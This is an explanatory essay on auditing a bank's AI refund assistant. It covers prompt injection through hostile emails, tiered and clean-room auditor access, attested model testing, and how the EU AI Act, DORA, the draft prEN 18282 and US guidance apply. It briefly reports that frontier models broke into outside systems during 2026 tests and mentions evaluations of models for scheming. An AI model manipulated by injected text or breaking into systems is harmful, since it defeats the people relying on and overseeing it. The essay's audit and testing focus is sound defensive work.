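Independent auditors with plenty of access can still miss a weakness that they do not know how to look for. Bramwell (2026) objects, in the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that an AI safety law in Illinois requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. That is a slight exaggeration, since the necessary skills exist but are spread across different professions.

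Desai also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Gomez and colleagues cite 2021 research that found internal audit teams often lack the specialised digital skills that automated auditing requires. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack an area of expertise use subcontractors or form consortia, and that accreditation should have different levels and specialities.

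Desai reports that the AICPA and AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification, which includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This combination is much closer to what the bank needs than a SOC 2 report alone, but the bank would still have to check whether the tests included hostile emails and a tool that moves money.

The bank's auditors could divide the work among three people: one who can read the program's code and settings, one who can write and adapt attacks, and one who can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

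Bodkin and colleagues set higher requirements for auditors who examine how developers do their research. These auditors would need to be as technically qualified as the experts they question and to get the same kind of introduction as new engineers. They could use AI to prepare but would have to understand the work well enough to question people about it. They would rotate between teams and would not audit any work they had contributed to. They would probably have to be embedded in the company for long periods, and Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to allow this. Rotation matters for outside auditors as well, because after a year in the company they may know it as well as employees do but also be as loyal to it.

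Their main proposal, the comprehension audit, tests the competence of the people responsible for a system. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they worry that staff approve work they do not understand. Auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it for perhaps 90 minutes. Staff could use AI to find files but not to answer questions. If they failed, releases that depended on the work would stop until they had filled the gaps in their understanding.

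If a quarter of the pieces of work would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding than an isolated case. The bank could apply it on a small scale by asking an engineer to explain, without help, what happens if the ledger is unavailable when the assistant requests a refund. If the engineer cannot answer, the auditors have found a gap in understanding that a record of approvals would not show.

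### Giving auditors access safely

How much an audit can establish depends on the kinds of information that the auditors see. Gomez and colleagues use four.

| Information | Examples | Sensitivity | What auditors cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board papers | Low | Who is responsible for a decision |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, test methods | Moderate | Whether the controls are well designed |
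| Operational | Interviews, incident records, watching staff at work | Medium to high | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Logs, configurations, test results, model weights | Highest | Whether technical controls work in practice |

Auditors who see only the first two kinds can often judge how controls are designed, but not whether they work that way in practice. Such a review can still be useful. METR reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether attackers could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model for dangerous purposes, and made recommendations from the documentation without access to the weights. But at Boeing, auditors later found that staff systematically failed to follow procedures described in documents on the 737 MAX.

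Tiered access gives each auditor only what their task requires. At a developer, a generalist might read policies and personnel records through ordinary company systems, while a few technical specialists examine weights, attack logs and security incidents. At the bank, the person testing the refund caps does not need to read customers' complaints. The limits should come from the audit plan, because managers could otherwise cite "least access" to withhold awkward evidence.

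In a clean room, auditors can examine sensitive material but cannot take it away. They work on a remote desktop that has no outside network connection and blocks copying, external drives and screen capture. The developer logs what they do. For the most sensitive items, auditors may have to come to a secured room at the developer's headquarters. Lawyers use similar arrangements when merging companies have to share commercial secrets. These controls cannot stop auditors from remembering what they read. The developer can also see from the log which weaknesses the auditors suspect, so someone outside the audited team should control it.

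A company can also limit how long auditors have access and how many requests they may make. OpenAI did this when it let the evaluation organisation Apollo Research inspect the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for signs of scheming. Such limits make it harder to copy a model through repeated queries, but they can make the evidence too weak. If the bank's auditors need 165 different hostile texts and the provider allows 50 requests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% even if the system passes every test. The auditors should work out their sample size before agreeing the limit.

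Another method uses hardware to let auditors test a model without seeing it. It relies on processors with a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner should not be able to read, and it could work like this:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a test program and check that it outputs nothing except the result.
2. The processor loads the program and the model into the protected area and computes a fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software or the model.
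3. It signs a statement containing the fingerprints, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This step is called attestation.
4. The auditor checks the signature and fingerprints, then sends the hostile texts in encrypted form, so that only the program inside the protected area can read them.
5. The program runs the test and releases one line, such as "4 of 500 attacks succeeded".

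The auditor never sees the weights, and the provider cannot train its model to resist the auditor's specific attacks before the next test because it never sees them. This arrangement would resolve much of the conflict between access and secrecy, but only for checks that a program can perform.

The result also depends on the chip's maker being trustworthy and on attackers not having found a way into the protected area. The fingerprint proves which model the auditor tested, but not that customers use the same one. To prove that, the live service would have to produce a signed statement with a matching fingerprint. The test would also miss the effect of any filter outside the protected area that screens customers' requests.

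Releasing only the total also makes the result less useful, because the auditor would know that four attacks succeeded but not which ones, or whether all four exploited the same weakness. The program could release the successful attack texts to the auditor alone, but the provider would eventually need to see them to repair the fault. A test of the model also cannot detect a lapse elsewhere in the system. The bank's auditors found the nine days without a ledger check in the deployment records, which no attested test of the provider's model would have included.

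## What the law requires, and whether compliance shows security

The bank's board also has to know whether the assistant complies with the law. Whether compliance shows that the assistant is secure depends on the kind of duty the law creates.

### Three kinds of duty

A law can require a company to be secure, to have a process for managing security, or to prove that it has done either. If a bank had a duty to keep outsiders from manipulating its AI assistant, a hostile email that succeeded in doing so would be evidence that the bank had broken the law, even if staff had followed every procedure. If the bank only had to have a process, it might not have broken the law, as long as it had assessed the risk, chosen controls and reviewed them. If it had to prove its security or its process, it would need records, tests or an outside assessment, and even a very secure bank could fail to comply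 by keeping poor records.

Most of the main rules mix these duties.

| Rule | Who must comply, and from when | Be secure | Have a process | Prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | "Appropriate" cybersecurity | Risk and quality management | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment, often by the provider itself |
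| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model developers, since August 2, 2025 | "Adequate" protection of the model and its infrastructure | Under a voluntary code, a security goal and measures to reach it | Documents for the EU's AI Office |
| DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks and other financial firms, since January 17, 2025 | Resilient systems, in general terms | Risk framework, supplier register, incident handling | Regular tests, internal audits, incident reports |
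| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models, since January 1, 2026 | No set level | A written framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights | Publication of the framework, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models; written to take effect on January 1, 2027 | No set level | A written safety framework | Publication and incident reports |
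| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | The Defense Department, and its AI contractors through their contracts | Depends on the rules the department writes | A department-wide AI security policy | Contract terms |

DORA matters most for the refund assistant because it applies to the bank whatever technology the bank uses. It makes the bank's management body responsible for technology risk and requires yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions. For those functions, the bank's contracts with technology suppliers must include rights of access, inspection and audit. This could give the auditors a legal basis for asking the model provider for evidence it would otherwise withhold. However, the bank decides whether answering complaints is a critical or important function. DORA contains no requirement specific to prompt injection, so the bank could run a conventional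 vulnerability scan every year without ever testing the assistant with a hostile email.

The European code of practice for general-purpose models is mainly about model theft. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to stating which attackers their defences should withstand and to protecting the model weights against them. Protecting the weights helps the bank indirectly, since a thief with a copy of the model can rehearse attacks in private, but it does not limit what the refund tool will pay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that developers may rely on a code that the European Commission has assessed as adequate, but that following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

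The Californian and New York laws mostly require developers to document their practices and follow them. A developer with modest security could comply if its framework described that security accurately. Publishing the framework still helps customers, who can compare it with the provider's sales material. The US defence act is unusual in naming prompt injection as a threat that the Defense Department's policy must address, but a European bank benefits only if its provider applies the same protections to commercial customers.

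### Does Article 15 apply to the assistant?

The EU AI Act contains the clearest duty to be secure. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against poisoned data, poisoned model components, inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. A hostile email fits the category of inputs designed to make the model err, although Article 15 does not use the term "prompt injection".

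Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, with technical solutions that suit the circumstances and risks. It requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not an attack success rate. Assessors could therefore disagree about whether a system complies, as they could with ETSI's standard.

As described so far, the bank's assistant is probably not high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) does not include answering complaints and refunding fees. The list does include assessing people's creditworthiness, so the assistant would become high-risk if the bank extended it to also decide who can have an overdraft. The bank would be the system's "provider" under the Act, even though it rents the model, because it built the system and uses it under its own name.

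The overdraft function would make Article 15 apply to the system, but the ability to pay out money to an attacker does not. The Act sorts systems mainly by their possible harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bank's loss of €5,000 a month to fraud is a different kind of harm. Auditors can therefore infer very little from the legal status "not high-risk" about how attractive the assistant is to attackers.

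The European Union planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as credit decisions, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the change to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, with separate rules for public authorities. If the bank launched its overdraft assistant in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design, Article 15 would still not apply to it in 2030, even though attacks would have improved. The exemption spares companies from having to rebuild working systems immediately, but it could also discourage the bank from redesigning a weak system, since a thorough redesign might trigger the full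 set of duties.

The Omnibus should make evidence easier to get, because it allows fines for breaking an existing duty. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its model, tools or components must agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give. A bank that buys a finished assistant and turns it into a credit assessor can also ask the seller for documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the seller had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The bank should check for such a clause before it signs, because the clause would let the seller refuse.

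### Most providers assess themselves

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including those used for credit decisions, do this through "internal control", without a notified body (an independent assessor designated by an EU country). Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body under that list, while AI in regulated products follows the assessment rules for the product. Verma and colleagues give the impression that an outsider does the assessment, because they describe notified bodies as responsible for evaluating high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education.

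The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the Act's steps for internal control. The bank would verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation to judge whether the assistant meets the requirements, and verify that it designed and developed the assistant as documented. This could be a rigorous check, because the documentation should include test results, and internal auditors who report to the board could challenge them. But nobody outside the bank has to attack the assistant or read the test results before customers use it.

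After a substantial modification, the provider must assess the system again. The Commission can require notified bodies to assess more of the Annex III uses if self-assessment proves ineffective. The Act has so far relied on self-assessment more than its reputation suggests, so the bank should describe a favourable result as its own assessment.

### Presumption of conformity, step by step

"Appropriate" is too vague for most engineers to build to, so EU product law lets technical standards fill in the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, it works like this:

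1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, and specifies which legal requirements it should cover.
2. Experts in a joint committee of two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, draft it. Commission officials attend meetings but do not write the text.
3. National standards bodies comment on the draft, and the European bodies publish the final version.
4. The Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
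5. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.
6. A system that complies with the listed standard is presumed to meet those requirements, so an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. If a standard dealt with poisoned training data but not with hostile inputs, a provider who followed it would still have to show separately how the system resists hostile inputs.

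The presumption's benefit to the bank is mostly legal. A supervisor could otherwise ask the bank to explain why its level of security is appropriate, but under the presumption the supervisor has to explain why a system that follows the standard is still not good enough. The presumption doesn't make the assistant any better at resisting hostile emails, so an auditor should treat it as a rule about who has to prove what, and ask for the test results behind it.

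### The missing cybersecurity standard

The standard that would give this presumption for Article 15's cybersecurity rules, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is a draft. Its public enquiry ran from May 15 to July 14, 2026, according to the Lithuanian standards body's website. A standard gives the presumption only once it is finished and listed in the Official Journal.

Under the draft, a provider considers the circumstances in which a system operates, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. For each of the five kinds of attack in Article 15, the draft sets out measures under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. A separate clause covers threats to generative models. The definitions include both direct and indirect prompt injection, which fills a gap in Article 15.

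Auditors need to be careful with the word "control", which the draft uses to mean a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. The bank's refund cap would be a control in that sense, but its injection filter would probably count as prevention or detection. If the bank copied its own list of controls into a form based on the draft, most of the entries could be under the wrong heading.

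CEN-CENELEC also states that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. Both points are realistic, since nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection. But two systems could therefore follow the standard with different defences and very different attack success rates. The draft has clauses on red-team testing, events that should trigger new tests, and acceptance criteria. The acceptance criteria deserve the closest reading, because if providers set their own, auditors would face the same problem as with the word "appropriate".

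The draft does not cover ordinary cybersecurity. Other rules still apply to the passwords, servers and networks around the assistant. A bank that followed the draft perfectly could still lose its data through a compromised software package, as LiteLLM's users did.

Faster publication may also leave weaknesses in the standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) explained that AI standards can skip the final vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome. The committee then leaves the comments it received for the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication. CEN and CENELEC call this measure exceptional and temporary, and it is defensible because companies have waited a long time for a usable standard. But even if a national body points out during the enquiry that a test is too weak, that test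 could still appear in the first version, and providers who follow that version could still benefit from the presumption of conformity once the Commission lists it.

### What a company can do in the meantime

The missing standard affects some companies more than others. A provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if there is neither a listed standard nor a substitute from the Commission. In the same situation, the bank would still assess its overdraft assistant itself. It would lose only the presumption of conformity, and it could show compliance in several other ways.

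The bank can make its own case for compliance directly under Article 15 by explaining which attacks it expects, why its controls are appropriate, and how it tested them. It can also use the draft standard as a checklist, even for the refund assistant, because CEN-CENELEC intends the draft to be usable for systems that are not high-risk. The bank should record which version it used and expect to revise its work when the final text is published.

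The Commission can also write a substitute for the standards, called common specifications. The European Commission's *Article 41* allows this if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely to be listed within a reasonable period. Following the specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a listed standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must justify that its own solution is at least as good, so they would be hard to ignore in practice.

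Two other EU laws offer shortcuts to compliance. The Omnibus added a paragraph to the AI Act that treats high-risk systems as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity rules if they meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This helps a company that sells AI software, but probably not a bank that built an assistant for its own use, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products on the market. That Act's main duties apply only from December 11, 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for Annex III. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.40-42*, a compliance reference site, a system is also presumed to comply if it is certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which sets up European certification schemes. The bank would need a scheme that covers its kind of system.

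An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission explains that the standard's goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system in the Act, and has asked for a new European standard instead. A supplier that presents its certificate as proof of compliance is either mistaken or trying to mislead the customer.

### A gap in US bank guidance

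The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Three federal agencies issued the guidance on April 17, 2026, for banks operating in the United States. It replaced guidance from 2011 on how banks should validate the models they use for tasks such as lending and pricing.

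The agencies consider the guidance most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of model risk breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice. An auditor would therefore be wrong to report a "violation" of the guidance, even for an ordinary credit model.

The scope produces odd results for the bank's assistant. It excludes the model that writes replies, because that model is generative, and the refund cap, because the cap is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it. It could include the injection filter if the filter is a conventional classifier that estimates how likely an email is to be hostile. The bank would then have formal guidance for validating the filter but none for the model that the filter protects.

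The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that generative tools remain subject to the general expectations about risk management and governance that apply to all banks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a similar point in May, as reported in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. But such general expectations give an auditor little to test against. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. The OCC has withdrawn its older guidance, including its handbook booklet on the subject, so auditors cannot go back to it.

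Bodkin and colleagues treat the exclusion as a sign that even the most mature discipline of risk management has no adequate way to handle these systems. I think that is half right. The agencies' methods assume a model that produces a number, such as an expected loss, which the bank can later compare with what happened. A polite reply to a customer has no such number, but a refund does, and several of the principles apply to refunds without much difficulty.

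| Principle in the guidance | What the bank's auditors could look for |
|---|---|
| Validation before first use | Tests with hostile emails before the launch, or tighter limits if the bank launched early |
| Comparison of outputs with real outcomes | A match between refunds and real charges on customers' accounts |
| Ongoing monitoring | New tests when the model, the customers or the assistant's tasks change |
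| Effective challenge | Testers who know the subject, did not build the assistant, and have enough authority to get it changed |
| Understanding of suppliers' models | What the provider discloses about design and performance, and the bank's own monitoring where it discloses little |
| Internal audit as evaluator | A judgement on whether the validation was rigorous, without repeating it |

The table does not cover attackers. The guidance deals with models that are wrong or that people use for the wrong purpose, and its methods work best when errors do not adapt to the controls. The auditors can voluntarily adopt the guidance as criteria for how the bank manages the assistant, but they should take the attack tests from elsewhere, such as OWASP or the AI Controls Matrix.

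### Three ways to organise compliance

The bank is now subject to DORA, possibly the AI Act, and perhaps US supervision, and its customers send questionnaires of their own. Most companies try to do the compliance work once instead of responding to each set of demands separately.

One strategy is to keep a single set of controls and map each control to every rule it helps to meet. If four rules require reviews of access rights, the auditors can test the assistant's permissions once and use the result four times. The bank pays mainly at the start, to have someone read all the rules, and again whenever a rule changes. This strategy covers the most rules for the money. It usually fails when someone maps a requirement to a control that doesn't meet it. For example, someone might mark "resilient against attempts to alter outputs" as met by the bank's firewall, without noticing that the firewall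 lets customers' emails through by design and that those emails can carry such attacks.

The bank could instead get certified to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. It would pay for preparation, the certification body and the repeat audits that keep the certificate valid. Customers would recognise the certificate, which can save a good deal of time on questionnaires. But it covers only what the standard and the scope statement cover, and it typically fails as evidence of security when the organisation keeps good documents but manages its system badly. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that extend to model development, yet both companies' models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. Two companies are too few to generalise from, and the standard was never meant to guarantee that such incidents wouldn't happen, but a customer who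 had read the certificates as that guarantee would have been wrong.

The remaining strategy is a structured argument, often called an assurance case. The bank states a claim about security, breaks it into smaller claims, and links each of these to evidence. For the refund assistant it might run as follows:

1. Hostile emails cost the bank at most €5,000 a month.
2. This holds because code limits each customer's refunds to €400 a month, and no attacker can control more than 12 customers' accounts.
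3. The code, the tests at the limit and the ledger support the claim about refunds.
4. The bank's identity checks support the claim about accounts.

The claim about accounts is the obvious weak point. Even if it is true, two attackers could appear in the same month. Neither a mapped list nor a certificate would have revealed this, because no rule mentions the number 12.

Assurance cases are slow to write, need people who understand both the system and the evidence, and have to be updated when the assistant changes. They typically fail because their writers want the claim to be true. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had undermined the work on the safety case. A bank that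 has already announced its assistant faces similar but milder pressure, so somebody who gains nothing from the launch should try to find flaws in the argument.

| Strategy | Main cost | Coverage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control set mapped to many rules | Reading and updating the mappings | Many rules, at moderate depth | A loose match hides a missing control |
| Certification to a standard | Preparation, fees and repeat audits | One standard, within the stated scope | Good processes around a weak system |
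| Structured argument | Skilled time, and revision after changes | A few claims, in depth | The writers overlook what would disprove the claim |

For this bank, I would use the mapped set for the many ordinary duties and write a structured argument for the two or three claims that, if wrong, could cost it a lot of money or expose customers' records. Certification is worth buying if customers or supervisors ask for it. A small company with no one to write an assurance case might reasonably start with certification instead, since that at least brings in an outsider.

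### From compliance to security in four premises

Whatever strategy the bank chooses, someone will eventually tell the board that the assistant is compliant and therefore secure. That inference needs four premises:

1. The rules cover the threats that matter.
2. The controls that meet the rules work.
3. The assessor would have noticed if they did not.
4. The threats have not changed since the assessment.

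All four have to hold. If the board were 90% confident in each and the four were independent, it could be only about 66% confident in all of them (0.9⁴). They are probably related, though, since a company that is careless about its controls may well hire a careless assessor. In the other 34% of cases, the assistant might still be secure, but compliance would no longer be a good reason to think so.

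The premise about coverage is weak for generative AI, though less so than in 2024. Article 15 and its draft standard deal with attacks on models, and DORA deals with the technology around them. Together they cover most of what threatens the bank, but a system can be subject to one and not the other. The refund assistant is subject to DORA but probably not to Article 15, and US guidance on models leaves it out. It could comply with every rule that applies to it without anyone having considered prompt injection.

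Auditors are best placed to support the premise about controls, because logs, settings and repeated tests provide direct evidence about it. But a filter that satisfies a loosely worded rule may miss many hostile emails.

Whether an assessor notices a failure depends on who the assessor is and how much they check. Under internal control, the assessor works for the provider. An outsider has more freedom to report bad news but often checks only a sample. Suppose the ledger check was off for nine days in March, and an assessor looks at whether it was running on 25 days picked at random from the 181 days from January through June. The assessor has about a one in four chance of missing all nine days, even though the deployment records would have shown the gap.

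The last premise will stop being true before the others do. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification of the system, but a new attack can emerge without any such modification. Providers must monitor high-risk systems after launch, and the Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. Good monitoring could reveal a new attack before it does much damage. Until it does, the bank's documents will cover only tests against earlier attacks.

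Despite these weaknesses, compliance is fair evidence that somebody is responsible for the assistant, keeps records and fixes known faults, all of which make attacks easier to survive. Non-compliance is often more informative. If the bank can't produce the supplier register that DORA requires, it probably doesn't know which packages its assistant depends on either, and the auditors can conclude this without testing any emails.

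### Do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

A simpler way to test whether compliance shows security is to compare breaches at certified and uncertified organisations, but the evidence of this kind is thin and mixed. The UK government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. The scheme requires a short list of concrete measures, such as prompt software updates, so a real effect is plausible. But organisations that choose to join are likely to be more careful already, so the figure cannot show how much of the difference is due to the scheme. It also measures insurance claims rather than breaches.

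A 2011 study by the economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman argued that TRUSTe checked little, so the seal appealed most to sites that needed to look better than they were. The study measured behaviour such as spam and harmful downloads, not break-ins, but it is still a useful warning about any AI badge that a supplier can earn by filling in a questionnaire.

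Neither result covers AI. A comparable study of AI certificates would be difficult for now, because ISO/IEC 42001 was only published in December 2023 and companies have little reason to disclose that a hostile email manipulated their assistant. Some will not know it happened, just as the organisations with Anthropic's models in their systems failed to notice them. Researchers could get an answer sooner by sending the same hostile emails to certified and uncertified assistants, with their owners' permission, and comparing how often the attacks succeed.
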